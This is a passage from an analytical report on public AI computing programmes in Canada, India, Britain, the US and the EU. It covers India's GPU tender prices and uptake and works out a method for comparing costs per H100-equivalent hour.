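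The subsidy adds computing only to the extent that Cohere would have bought less without it. If Cohere would have bought the same amount in the United States, the government has paid to move that computing to Canada. That seems to have been part of the aim, since an official told Hemmadi that the government wanted Cohere to stay Canadian.

Some Canadian data centre operators objected to the government helping to finance an American rival's building. The official replied that Cohere, not the government, had chosen CoreWeave, and that the deal was likely to be a one-off. The official added that later awards would probably go to Canadian firms that supply computing.

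In October 2026 the government also agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). The government will receive equity in return. The investment should not be counted as a computing budget, because Cohere can spend the money on other things.

### Subsidies and guarantees for smaller firms

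The Access Fund helps Canadian firms rent computing if they have fewer than 500 employees and computing costs of between C$100,000 and C$5 million. According to BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (2026), it covers up to 50 per cent of the bill, or up to 80 per cent if the provider is Canadian-owned. The higher rate was 67 per cent until November 2026.

A higher subsidy rate makes Canadian providers more attractive but reduces the amount of computing the fund can support. C$1 billion could support C$2 billion of purchases at a rate of 50 per cent, but only C$1.25 billion at 80 per cent. So far the government has committed just over C$118 million to 89 companies, an average of C$1.3 million each.

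Subsidies also work less well when there is little computing capacity to buy. Ali Asaria of Transformer Lab told BetaKit, "Almost nobody has capacity available at any price." In such a market, a subsidy may help one company outbid another, or let providers charge more, without adding any chips.

To increase the supply, the 2026 federal budget promised to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 megawatts of computing, according to BetaKit's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026). Canada now has about 300 megawatts of AI data centre capacity. Developers need large purchase commitments before they can borrow money to build, and they prefer established foreign customers to start-ups with little cash. The government is still working out the details but appears to be planning to group start-ups and guarantee their purchases.

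Such a guarantee could support far more computing than the SCIP grant. At Epoch AI's figure of US$38 billion per gigawatt, 500 megawatts would cost about US$19 billion to build, or 30 times SCIP's budget. The cost to the government is much harder to predict. The government might pay almost nothing if the start-ups buy what they promised, but it could face a very large bill if many of them fail.

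## India's AI Mission, which buys GPU-hours by tender

In India's public AI computing scheme, private companies own the chips and rent them out by the hour, and the government pays part of the bill for start-ups, researchers and public bodies. By March 2026 companies had offered 38,231 AI chips, seven times as many as Isambard-AI contains, though far fewer are in use.

The scheme is part of the IndiaAI Mission, which India's cabinet approved in March 2024. *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) presented to parliament, puts the total outlay at ₹10,371.92 crore over five years. A crore is 10 million, so this is about ₹104 billion, or $1.2 billion at the early 2025 exchange rate of roughly ₹86 to the dollar. Computing gets ₹4,563 crore (about $530 million), or 44 per cent of the total. The rest goes to start-up finance, model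 development, training courses and other work.

### How the tender works

An agency called IndiaAI runs the scheme for the ministry. It works in six steps:

1. Companies quote an hourly price for each type of chip they can supply, with separate prices for on-demand use and for rentals of one, six and twelve months.
2. The company with the lowest bid for a chip type, known as the L1 bid, joins the approved list first. Its rivals can join if they agree to match that price.
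3. Approved companies have six months to install their chips, and they connect them to a central website, the IndiaAI Compute Portal.
4. Start-ups, researchers and public bodies apply for GPU-hours through the portal. IndiaAI considers whether they are eligible, how many hours they want and how much subsidy they need.
5. The lowest bidder supplies the user first. If it runs out of chips, the next-lowest bidder gets the order, according to Convergence Now.
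6. The government pays up to 40 per cent of the bill, and the user pays the rest.

The first round took about five months. MeitY invited bids in August 2024, and 19 companies responded. On 22 January 2025, officials opened the price bids of the ten that had passed the technical checks. Approval lasts three years, with an option for a fourth, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025).

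The matching rule lets a small supplier set the price for a large one. E2E Networks made the lowest bid for the main type of H100 but had committed only 700 of them. Yotta Data Services expected to supply up to 8,192 more once E2E ran out, according to CIO Insider. Companies do not have to match the lowest bid. The first round produced an approved list of 18,693 GPUs, but when Inc42's *Reliance Jio, Other GPU L1 Bidders In IndiaAI Mission To Get Workloads* reported on the tender, the ten companies had offered only 14,517 at the lowest rates.

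### The lowest bids

The table shows the lowest bids for one chip for one hour, before any subsidy. The January prices come from MeitY and the May prices from the Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025).

| Chip | January 2025, on demand | January 2025, 12-month rental | May 2025, on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | No bid | No bid | ₹323 |
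| Nvidia H200 (SXM version) | ₹140 | ₹100 | ₹140 |
| Nvidia H100 (SXM version) | ₹170 | ₹130 | ₹153 |
| Nvidia A100, 80 GB | ₹151 | ₹90 | ₹136 |
| AMD MI325X | ₹188 | ₹95 | ₹169 |
| AMD MI300X | ₹210 | ₹185 | ₹168 |
| Amazon Trainium | ₹136 | ₹136 | ₹130 |
| Nvidia L40S | ₹75 | ₹50 | ₹68 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | ₹64 | ₹38 | ₹58 |
| Nvidia L4 | ₹50 | ₹25 | ₹45 |

An H100 costs ₹153 (about $1.77) an hour, a little less than the $2 that DeepSeek assumed for its training run. Storage is extra, at ₹1.20 per gigabyte per month for the fast kind. The lowest bids for moving data in and out were zero.

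Some of the prices are a poor guide to cost. The H200 is newer than the H100 and has more memory, yet it is cheaper. In March 2026 a server with eight A100s cost ₹3,176 an hour, while one with twice the GPU memory cost ₹1,087, according to IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*. Companies bid separately for each configuration, so the lowest bid may simply reflect how many of them competed for it.

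MeitY's published discounts are no more reliable. It claimed a saving of 88 per cent on a server with eight H100s, based on a market price of ₹1,401 per GPU-hour, but it gave a market price of ₹480 for a single H100 of the same type.

The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, put the average bid at ₹115.85 (about $1.34) per GPU-hour and the world price at $2.50 to $3, according to Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*. However, the average dates from the first round of bidding and includes many small chips.

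### What users pay

Officials usually say users pay about ₹65 per GPU-hour. That is plausible as an average, since a 40 per cent subsidy on the average bid would leave ₹70. But according to an answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, the ₹65 figure excludes selected high-end GPUs. With the same subsidy, users pay about ₹92 an hour for an H100 and about ₹194 for a B200. The Press Information Bureau's *India's AI Moment* (2026) nevertheless applied the ₹65 price to more than 38,000 "high-end GPUs".

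Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt for particular tasks, get a larger subsidy. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that the government pays their whole computing bill, but its figures for the largest award show a subsidy of 40 per cent. Sarvam, a start-up building language models, received 4,096 H100s from Yotta, with a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore towards a cost of ₹246.71 crore. The other 60 per cent may have come from the mission's separate budget for model development, but neither the government nor Sarvam has published the terms.

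The Sarvam award still helps check the tender prices. According to the website veda.ng, it lasted six months, which works out to about 18 million GPU-hours at ₹138 each. The lowest six-month bid for that type of H100 was ₹139, so Yotta seems to have supplied a very large order at the tender price.

### What is in the fleet

The 38,231 figure counts chips of very different sizes, and some of them are not GPUs. The third round of bidding, for example, added 3,850 units, of which 1,050 were Trillium TPUs, AI chips that Google designs (ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*). An undated IndiaAI table, probably more recent than the March count, lists 45,081 chips from 14 companies.

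| Chips | Number | Share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16,496 | 37% |
| Nvidia B200 | 8,192 | 18% |
| Nvidia H200 | 7,916 | 18% |
| Google Trillium TPU | 5,548 | 12% |
| Nvidia L40S and L4 | 3,581 | 8% |
| AMD MI300X and MI325X | 1,224 | 3% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 1,200 | 3% |
| Nvidia A100 | 676 | 1% |
| Intel Gaudi 2 and 3 | 248 | 1% |

IndiaAI's user guide suggests the L4 GPU for jobs such as detecting signatures, and servers with eight H100s for training models with 70 to 100 billion parameters. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research body at the Indian Institute of Science, complained in *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) that a major portion of the GPUs are better suited to running models than to training the largest ones. H100s, H200s and B200s make up 72 per cent of the fleet, which seems to contradict him, but he may be right about the chips that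 users can actually get.

This mix also makes ₹115.85 too low as an average for the current fleet. Weighted by the number of chips of each type, on-demand prices average about ₹175 per hour, excluding the TPUs, which have no published bid. Most of the increase comes from Yotta's B200s.

### Offered, installed and in use

When officials say that GPUs have been "onboarded", they mean that companies have agreed to supply them. The chips may not be installed yet, and users may not want them.

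| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 34,333 | Offered after two rounds |
| June 2025 | About 17,300 | Installed |
| March 2026 | 38,231 | Offered after three rounds |
| Reported by August 2026 | 33,099 | Committed by companies |
| Same report | 12,638 | Assigned to users |
| Same report | 7,418 | In use |

The June 2025 figure comes from Outlook Business's *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. Two of the ten first-round companies, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, had not deployed any chips by then, although their deadline was seven weeks away. Yotta had installed about half of its share, according to Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission*.

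The last three numbers come from a letter that IndiaAI sent to the companies. The Economic Times reported the letter, and veda.ng, which repeats the numbers, warns that the ministry has not published them. If they are right, only 22 per cent of the committed chips were in use, though that is still more chips than Isambard-AI has.

Official figures on approved projects also suggest low use. In March 2026 there were 190 approved projects, of which 78 came from government bodies and only 27 from established academics and researchers (IANS, *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem*, 2026). By August there were 237, with 9.3 million approved GPU-hours (ANI, *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, 2026), enough to run the mission's 38,231 GPUs for ten days. But the Sarvam award alone was for about twice that many GPU-hours, so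 the 9.3 million figure probably excludes most of the work on foundation models.

In October 2026 a senior official told Business Standard, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). The government now plans to encourage the winning bidders to sell computing time to customers worldwide at commercial prices.

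### The budget and the money spent

The mission has spent far less than its five-year ceiling suggests. The table covers the whole mission, including the parts unrelated to computing. India's financial year runs from April to March.

| Year | First budget | Revised budget | Spent or received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | ₹552 crore | ₹173 crore | ₹19 crore spent |
| 2025–26 | ₹2,000 crore | ₹800 crore | About ₹380 crore received by 9 February 2026 |
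| 2026–27 | ₹1,000 crore | Not yet published | Not yet published |

The first two figures for 2024–25 come from Outlook Business's *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*, and the later budgets from Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). IndiaAI had received ₹401 crore in total by 9 February 2026, according to a parliamentary answer that veda.ng cites. That is 3.9 per cent of the outlay, almost two years after the cabinet approved it. Even if the government spent its full budgets of ₹800 crore and then ₹1,000 crore, it would have used only 18 per cent of the outlay after three of the five years.

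The amount paid out in computing subsidies is less clear. Outlook Business put it at ₹112 crore in mid-2025. In February 2026 the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, wrote that the mission had "disbursed" over ₹1,100 crore, more than 85 per cent of it for Indian generative AI models. The mission had received only ₹401 crore for all its work by then, so most of the ₹1,100 crore had probably been approved but not yet paid.

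### What full use would cost

Renting the whole fleet for a year at the average bid would cost

38,231 chips × 8,760 hours × ₹115.85 ≈ ₹38.8 billion, or about ₹3,900 crore.

The computing budget of ₹4,563 crore would therefore last about 14 months if every chip ran all the time and the government paid the whole bill. Spread over five years, it could pay for 24 per cent of the fleet's hours at full subsidy, or 59 per cent if users paid their 60 per cent share. Most of the subsidy goes to foundation models, so the share it could fund is probably closer to 24 per cent. The 7,418 chips in use are 19 per cent of the fleet.

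So the government never budgeted for anything near full use of 38,231 chips. The mission's original target was 10,000 GPUs, and renting that many for five years at the average bid would cost ₹5,100 crore, fairly close to the actual budget of ₹4,563 crore. The fleet has since almost quadrupled on paper, but the budget has stayed the same. Dividing that budget by 38,231 chips gives about ₹1.2 million ($14,000) per chip, which is meaningless as a price.

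### The case for renting

Renting gave India a lot of computing quickly. Yotta had 4,096 H100s for Sarvam in early May 2025, less than nine months after MeitY invited bids, compared with 23 months for Isambard-AI. But Yotta was fast because it already had chips. It told CIO Insider that it had more than 10,000 GPUs ready and could supply many of them almost at once. A buyer in a country without such a stock would have to wait for companies to order and install GPUs, as Jio's customers did.

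The tender also left the companies, rather than the government, with most of the loss from idle chips. If the government had bought all 38,231 chips at Isambard-AI's rough value of £25,000 each, it would have spent about $1.3 billion, more than the whole mission's outlay. Many of India's chips are cheaper than that, but the government would still have owned tens of thousands of chips that few people wanted to use.

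Chips also lose value quickly. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026), the columnist Nishant Sahdev argues that a GPU is outdated within a few years, that computing will get cheaper without public money, and that India should spend more on data instead. But if a government pays for computing anyway, the short life of chips favours renting, because the supplier is left with the old ones. India added B200s to its list four months after the first round without having to replace anything.

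### Doubts about price, capacity and ownership

It is unclear whether companies can keep supplying chips at these prices. IndiaAI's March 2026 list had the same on-demand prices for the H100 and B200 as the May 2025 bids, but users have taken up so few chips that the companies have not had to supply most of them at those rates.

The companies' finances look difficult at current levels of use. An H100 rented at ₹153 an hour all year would bring in about $15,500. At a purchase price of £25,000, or about $33,000, it would pay for itself in just over two years, before electricity, staff and buildings. If customers used it only 22 per cent of the time, that would take almost ten years. Cloud companies generally plan for full use and want their money back within three years, according to Outlook Business. One official told Business Standard that the companies could not offer the lowest-bid prices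 to customers worldwide. Other buyers should therefore be careful about treating ₹153 as a market price.

A second problem is that the capacity is scattered. Yotta has 39 per cent of the 45,081 chips, and seven of the other companies have between 1,000 and 1,080 each, usually of several types. This is enough for most research projects, but the whole fleet cannot train a model as one machine. The largest groups of identical chips are Yotta's 8,192 H100s and 8,192 B200s. Each group would be a bigger machine than Isambard-AI if its chips are in one place and properly connected.

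Users have also complained about the service. Abhijeet Kate, a consultant, told Singh that a seven-day limit on leases creates "real operational risk" for companies adapting models. The limit can't apply to everyone, since the tender has prices for rentals of up to a year. Subbarao said that reliable service mattered as much as buying hardware, and pointed to past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, a public AI supercomputer. Those breakdowns show that public machines can be unreliable too, so they are not evidence against renting.

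The government does not own the chips, which matters less than it seems because they will be old when the agreements end. But a public centre would also leave behind a building, a power connection and experienced staff, which keep their value for longer than chips do.

India may also get equity in return for its money. The government is set to take a 1 to 2 per cent stake in Sarvam, linked to the company's computing subsidy, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. The funding round values Sarvam at $1.5 billion, so the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, compared with a reported subsidy of about $11 million.

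### More chips, longer contracts and a public machine

In February 2026 Vaishnaw promised 20,000 more GPUs within weeks. *MeitY adds 24,000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation* later reported a total of 62,000 and a long-term goal of 200,000. But the additional GPUs may not have arrived. Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, on a government website updated in November, still gave the total as "more than 38 thousand".

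Nine companies have passed the technical stage of a fourth round of bidding, and Yotta has offered 17,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Bidders complained that rising costs and short contracts would make such investments hard to sustain, according to *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*. The ministry has since changed the terms of its latest round, in which it wants 10,000 new GPUs. Officials told Business Standard that the government will buy five years of GPU time from the winners and pass it on to users as they apply.

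Paying for 10,000 GPUs for five years could cost more than the mission's entire computing budget. Business Standard's source gave example prices of ₹57 an hour for an Intel chip and ₹168 for an AMD chip. At those prices, the total would be about ₹2,500 crore or ₹7,400 crore. At the B200's price of ₹323 an hour, it would be ₹14,100 crore, more than the budget for the whole mission. Users' payments would cover some of this if enough users came.

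The new terms should make it easier for companies to borrow and invest. The government also takes on the risk of paying for hours that nobody uses and for chips that become outdated, though it still won't own the chips.

According to ANI, the government has also ordered an AI system of its own, with a speed of about 1.1 exaFLOP per second, for a public data centre in Delhi. If that speed is for 8-bit numbers, the system is equivalent to only about 560 H100s. If it is for 64-bit numbers, the system would need almost 30,000 chips like those in Isambard-AI, which seems very unlikely for this programme. The government has not announced a price.

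## Converting the five programmes to one unit of cost

India publishes a price for one chip for one hour, Britain publishes a price for a whole machine, and the US plan gives a price for six years of service. To compare them, we convert each price to the cost of one H100-equivalent for one hour. Most of the programmes cost between about $1.25 and $2.90 per hour if users fill 80 per cent of the available hours. The German machine JUPITER costs about 60 cents.

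### The calculation

1. Choose one currency and one year. The figures here use rounded exchange rates for 2025: £1 = $1.33, €1 = $1.13 and $1 = ₹86.5.
2. Strip each price to the same items. Ideally the purchase price covers chips, servers, network and storage, with tax, buildings and running costs listed separately. Few governments publish enough detail for this, so a planner often has to note what is still in the price.
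3. Convert the chips to H100-equivalents. Divide each chip's peak speed by that of an H100, using the same number format for both.
4. Divide the purchase price by the machine's years of service.
5. Add one year's running costs.
6. Divide by the number of hours that users will fill in a year.

If *N* is the number of chips, the number of H100-equivalents is

*H* = *N* × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100).

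With a purchase price *K*, a life of *T* years, yearly running costs *O* and a share *u* of hours filled, the cost of one H100-equivalent for one hour is

(*K* ÷ *T* + *O*) ÷ (*H* × 8,760 × *u*).

A shorter version is useful when only the price per H100-equivalent, *p*, and the running costs as a share of the purchase price, *r*, are known:

*p* × (1 ÷ *T* + *r*) ÷ (8,760 × *u*).

Both versions leave out interest, which governments rarely include in a programme's price. With interest at rate *d*, 1 ÷ *T* becomes *d* ÷ (1 − (1 + *d*)^−*T*). Over five years at 4 per cent, this raises the yearly capital charge from 20 to 22.5 per cent of the purchase price. Epoch AI uses 24 per cent for commercial servers, because companies pay more for capital than governments do.

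The US plan's costs are in 2022 dollars, and US consumer prices rose by about 10 per cent from 2022 to 2025. The figures below are not adjusted for this inflation, because chip prices do not follow consumer prices.

### Conversion factors

The factors below come from the peak speeds that chip makers publish for several number formats. They exclude the higher ratings that apply when a chip can skip zeros.

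| Chip | 8-bit peak, 10¹² operations per second | Factor at 8-bit | Factor at 16-bit | Factor at 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 0.315 | 0.315 | 0.29 |
| Nvidia H100, GH200 and H200 | 1,979 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 0.55 |
| Nvidia GB200, per GPU | 5,000 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 0.60 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4,500 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 0.02 |
| Nvidia L40S | 733 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
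| Nvidia L4 | 242 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| AMD MI250X | 383 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 1.43 |
| AMD MI300X and MI325X | 2,615 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 2.44 |
| AMD MI355X | 5,033 | 2.54 | 2.54 | 1.17 |
| Intel Max 1550 | 1,664 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Google Trillium TPU | 1,836 | 0.93 | 0.93 | None |

The A100, MI250X, Max 1550 and Trillium have no 8-bit format for decimal numbers, so their 8-bit speeds are for whole numbers. AMD's MI430X is missing because no chip count has been published for LUMI-AI or Alice Recoque, the two machines that will use it.

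The choice of number format can reverse a comparison between chips. A thousand MI250X chips equal 190 H100s at 8 bits, 390 at 16 bits and 1,430 at 64 bits. AMD designed the MI250X for scientific simulation, while Nvidia gave up almost all of the B300's 64-bit speed to make room for AI work. The 8-bit factor suits a centre that will train recent models, and the 16-bit factor is safer if many users will run older programs. The two factors are the same for most chips in the table.

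Some recent chips also have a 4-bit format. The H100 does not, so it runs 4-bit work at its 8-bit speed. On that basis, a GB200 counts as about five H100s. Developers use 4-bit numbers mainly to run finished models, so this factor is too high for a centre that will mostly train models.

Comparing machines by peak speed also favours some chips over others, because programs reach a different share of the peak on each chip. In the June 2025 world ranking, which TechFinitive reproduced, JUPITER reached 85 per cent of its peak, Isambard-AI 78 per cent and LUMI, a Finnish machine with MI250X chips, 71 per cent. The ranking uses a 64-bit test, so it is weak evidence about AI training, but it suggests peak-based conversion factors can be wrong by 10 or 20 per cent.

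### Isambard-AI in full

Isambard-AI is the easiest machine to convert because each of its chips counts as one H100. The British government counts them as H100s in *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on large supercomputers, lists them as H200s, while the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* describes them as H100s with 96 gigabytes of memory. The disagreement does not affect the conversion because the H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed.

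The purchase price of £225 million, divided by 5,448 chips, is about £41,000 per chip. The yearly cost is

£225 million ÷ 5 + £15 million = £60 million.

The 5,448 chips can supply 47.7 million chip-hours a year (5,448 × 8,760). Each chip-hour costs £1.26 ($1.67) if users fill all of them, £1.40 at the 90 per cent use that Olson reported, and £1.57 ($2.09) at 80 per cent.

| Assumption changed | Full use | 80% use |
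|---|---|---|
| None | £1.26 | £1.57 |
| The £225 million already includes five years of running costs | £0.94 | £1.18 |
| Tax of 20 per cent removed from the purchase price | £1.10 | £1.38 |
| Service lasts six years | £1.10 | £1.38 |
| Interest at 4 per cent | £1.37 | £1.72 |
| Service ends with the grant in December 2029, after about 4.4 years | £1.38 | £1.73 |
| Running costs at the US ceiling of 20 per cent a year | £1.89 | £2.36 |

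The second row is unlikely but possible, because the grant terms in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 4* do not separate purchase from running costs. The government guidance page *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2026) gives some support for counting running costs separately. It puts investment in Isambard-AI and Dawn at about £350 million by 2030, £50 million more than the £300 million announced for the two machines in 2023. If £300 million of that is for Isambard-AI, the other £50 million is for Dawn. If the extra £50 million is instead the running cost of both machines for five years, Isambard-AI's share is at most £10 million a year, and an hour at full use costs £1.15 or less.

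Assuming 80 per cent use looks cautious for a machine that is free to use. Isambard-AI's first open call lasted a few weeks and attracted enough demand to fill the machine for a year, according to TechInformed. A joint facility that charged its users might find it harder to reach 80 per cent.

### India's rate and the rental market

India's lowest bid for an H100 is ₹153, or about $1.77, an hour. That is between the two hourly costs for Isambard-AI, and it does not rise when chips are idle. Isambard-AI is cheaper only if users use more than about 94 per cent of its available hours.

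The factors also show which Indian bids are good value. The table compares the bids with the median prices cloud companies advertised in November 2026, taken from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*.

| Chip | Indian bid, per chip-hour | Indian bid, per H100-equivalent | Advertised price, per chip-hour | Advertised price, per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $1.57 | $4.99 | $1.94 | $6.15 |
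| H100 | $1.77 | $1.77 | $3.92 | $3.92 |
| H200 | $1.62 | $1.62 | $4.61 | $4.61 |
| B200 | $3.73 | $1.64 | $7.99 | $3.51 |
| MI300X | $1.94 | $1.47 | $2.92 | $2.21 |

The A100 is the cheapest chip in the table per hour but the most expensive per unit of computing power. Customers may still have good reasons to rent one, for example if their programs need its memory but not much speed. The B200 costs twice as much per hour as the H100 but slightly less for the same amount of work.

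India's newer list of 45,081 chips comes to about 51,000 H100-equivalents. The B200s are 18 per cent of the chips but provide more than a third of the computing power. The chips other than the TPUs cost on average about ₹151 per H100-equivalent-hour, almost the same as the H100 bid, so the H100 price is a fair one to use for the Indian programme.

Advertised prices overstate what customers pay. In mid-October 2026 the price of completed H100 rentals from specialised cloud companies was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two figures come from different samples, so the gap between them does not measure the discount customers receive. Advertised prices also vary widely. Sarı found H200s listed at prices from $2.09 to $13.78.

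On these figures, Isambard-AI costs less than completed rentals if users fill more than about 61 per cent of its hours, and less than the $3.92 median list price if they fill more than 43 per cent. But a government that buys a machine commits itself for years, and companies give large discounts on rentals of that length. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares contracts by their yearly price per megawatt of computing. Contracts of three to six months cost about $40 million, and five-year contracts between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. Isambard-AI costs £60 million a year for five megawatts, or about $16 million per megawatt. Owning it is therefore not clearly cheaper than a five-year rental, especially since newer chips do more work per megawatt.

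Rental prices are also unstable, so a comparison between buying and renting can go out of date before a government has finished its tender. An H100 index described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023, when Britain ordered Isambard-AI, to $2.80 in March 2026. Contract prices, however, rose from $1.45–2.00 in November 2025 to $2.00–2.70 in March 2026. By late November 2026, sellers had unsold servers and rental rates were falling again, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

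### The US estimate

The NAIRR Task Force specified computers with four GPUs but not the type of GPU, so converting its plan requires an extra assumption. The hardware budget of about $1 billion works out at $12,000 to $16,000 per GPU. If the GPUs are A100s, the standard choice when the Task Force wrote the plan, that is about $40,000 to $51,000 per H100-equivalent. With annual running costs at 20 per cent of the hardware cost and a five-year life, an H100-equivalent hour costs $1.80 to $2.32 at full use. Over the six years in the plan, it costs $1.65 to $2.12.

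If providers spent the same money on H100s instead, the cost per H100-equivalent would fall by more than two-thirds. The plan's cost per unit of computing therefore depends mostly on which chips providers buy, a choice the Task Force left to them.

### Three EuroHPC contracts

MeluXina-AI has the best cost data of the new European machines. Its €80 million contract pays for 1,008 GPUs, at about $90,000 each. Each GPU counts as 2.53 H100s, so the price per H100-equivalent is about $35,500. The running costs are not public. If they are 7 to 14 per cent of the purchase price a year, as for Isambard-AI and JUPITER, an H100-equivalent hour costs $1.09 to $1.38 at full use.

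MeluXina-AI's unit cost also depends heavily on the number format. With running costs at 14 per cent, the same machine at the same total cost works out at $0.69 per H100-equivalent-hour at 4 bits, $1.38 at 8 bits and $5.83 at 64 bits.

HammerHAI probably has about 750 GPUs of the same type, judging by the speed EuroHPC JU advertises. At that count, its €55 million contract comes to $33,000 per H100-equivalent, close to MeluXina-AI's price.

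JUPITER is the outlier, with a contract cost of about €11,400 ($12,900) per chip. At full use, a chip-hour costs only 50 cents, including the machine's running costs of about €38 million a year.

### Canada

We cannot calculate an independent hourly cost from Canada's C$890 million budget because nobody has chosen the hardware. We would have to assume a cost per chip, and doubling the budget would then double the number of chips and leave the hourly cost unchanged.

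At MeluXina-AI's price per chip, with running costs of 7 to 20 per cent and a five-year life, an hour at full use would cost $1.10 to $1.63. Spreading the price over the four and a half years of service that the federal money may cover would raise the range to $1.19 to $1.72. These figures show what a Canadian machine might cost if it resembled the one in Luxembourg, so they shouldn't count as a fifth piece of evidence.

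### The five programmes side by side

The table uses 8-bit factors, a five-year life and no interest.

| Programme | Price per chip | Price per H100-equivalent | Running cost per year, as share of purchase | Hour at full use | Hour at 80% use | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: NAIRR plan | $12,000–16,000 | $40,000–51,000 | 20% | $1.80–2.32 | $2.25–2.90 | Weak: an unfunded estimate, and the chip type is assumed |
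| UK: Isambard-AI | $55,000 | $55,000 | 7% | $1.67 | $2.09 | Good for the machine, fair for running costs |
| EU: MeluXina-AI | $90,000 | $35,500 | 7–14%, assumed | $1.09–1.38 | $1.37–1.72 | Good for price and chip count, weak for running costs |
| EU: HammerHAI | $83,000 | $33,000 | 7–14%, assumed | $1.01–1.27 | $1.26–1.59 | Good for price, fair for chip count, weak for running costs |
| EU: JUPITER | $12,900 | $12,900 | 14% | $0.50 | $0.62 | Good for price, fair for running costs, but may leave out a building |
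| Canada: planned supercomputer | $90,000, assumed | $35,500, assumed | 7–20%, assumed | $1.10–1.63 | $1.37–2.03 | Illustration only |
| India: H100 tender | None | None | Included in the rate | $1.77 | $1.77 | Good as a bid, doubtful as a price companies could sustain at scale |

### Why the costs differ

The most useful comparison is between Isambard-AI and JUPITER, which use the same type of chip. Their buyers both signed contracts in October 2023, but Britain paid more than four times as much per chip for Isambard-AI.

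Differences in what the prices include explain part of this. JUPITER's price leaves out VAT, most of the storage and perhaps the building, while Isambard-AI's includes a data centre, storage and probably tax. But McIntosh-Smith roughly valued Isambard-AI's chips alone at £25,000 each, about two and a half times what EuroHPC JU paid per chip for the whole of JUPITER. The most likely explanation for the rest is a discount. JUPITER was more than four times as large as Isambard-AI, and suppliers may have accepted a low margin to build Europe's first exascale machine, so a new buyer may not get the same price.

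Newer chips lower the cost of computing, but by less than their speed suggests. A GPU in MeluXina-AI is 2.5 times as fast as one in Isambard-AI and costs about 1.6 times as much, so the price per H100-equivalent is 35 per cent lower. If Isambard-AI's price includes tax, the difference falls to about 22 per cent before any allowance for its data centre.

Large commercial sites are cheaper still. Epoch AI estimates the full cost of a one-gigawatt site at $8.5 billion a year. If a rack of 72 GB200s draws about 130 kilowatts, such a site holds around 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and each costs about 70 cents an hour at full use, including a commercial return on capital. If the chips last only three years, the cost rises to about $1.06.

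Running costs also affect the result. Applying the US ceiling of 20 per cent to Isambard-AI, instead of its own 7 per cent, would raise the cost of an hour by half. But a higher share in the table does not always mean higher running costs per chip. JUPITER's running costs are 14 per cent of its purchase price, twice Isambard-AI's share, but come to about $1,800 per chip a year, compared with $3,700 for Isambard-AI. JUPITER's share is high because its chips were cheap. In the US plan, 20 per cent comes to between $2,500 and $3,200 per chip.

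Electricity and staff costs do not rise just because a chip costs more to buy. At 14 per cent, each GPU in MeluXina-AI would cost about $12,600 a year to run, seven times as much as one in JUPITER. The MeluXina-AI GPU does use more power, and a small machine spreads its staff costs over fewer chips, but the true figure is probably lower. A planner who knows the site's power use and staffing should calculate running costs directly and use the percentages as a check.

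### Common errors

The most common mistake is to divide a multi-year programme budget by the number of chips. Dividing the US plan's $2.65 billion by 64,000 to 82,000 GPUs gives $32,000 to $41,000 each, more than two and a half times the hardware budget per GPU. India's figure of $14,000 per chip comes from the same mistake.

Advertised speeds cause a similar problem because they can refer to different number formats. MeluXina-AI's rating matches Nvidia's 4-bit figure for its chips, while JUPITER's is for 8-bit numbers. MeluXina-AI costs €4.0 million per advertised exaFLOP per second, close to JUPITER's €3.4 million. At 8 bits, and without the speedup from skipping zeros, MeluXina-AI costs €15.9 million and JUPITER €5.7 million.

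Hourly rates need as much care. The US plan's $2.50 rate covers four GPUs, and India's ₹65 rate excludes the subsidy. Comparing a public machine's hourly cost at full use with an on-demand rental price also favours the public machine in two ways. It assumes that no hour goes unused, and it compares a five-year commitment with a rental that the customer can end the same day.

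## How far the programmes fall below a frontier-scale training cluster

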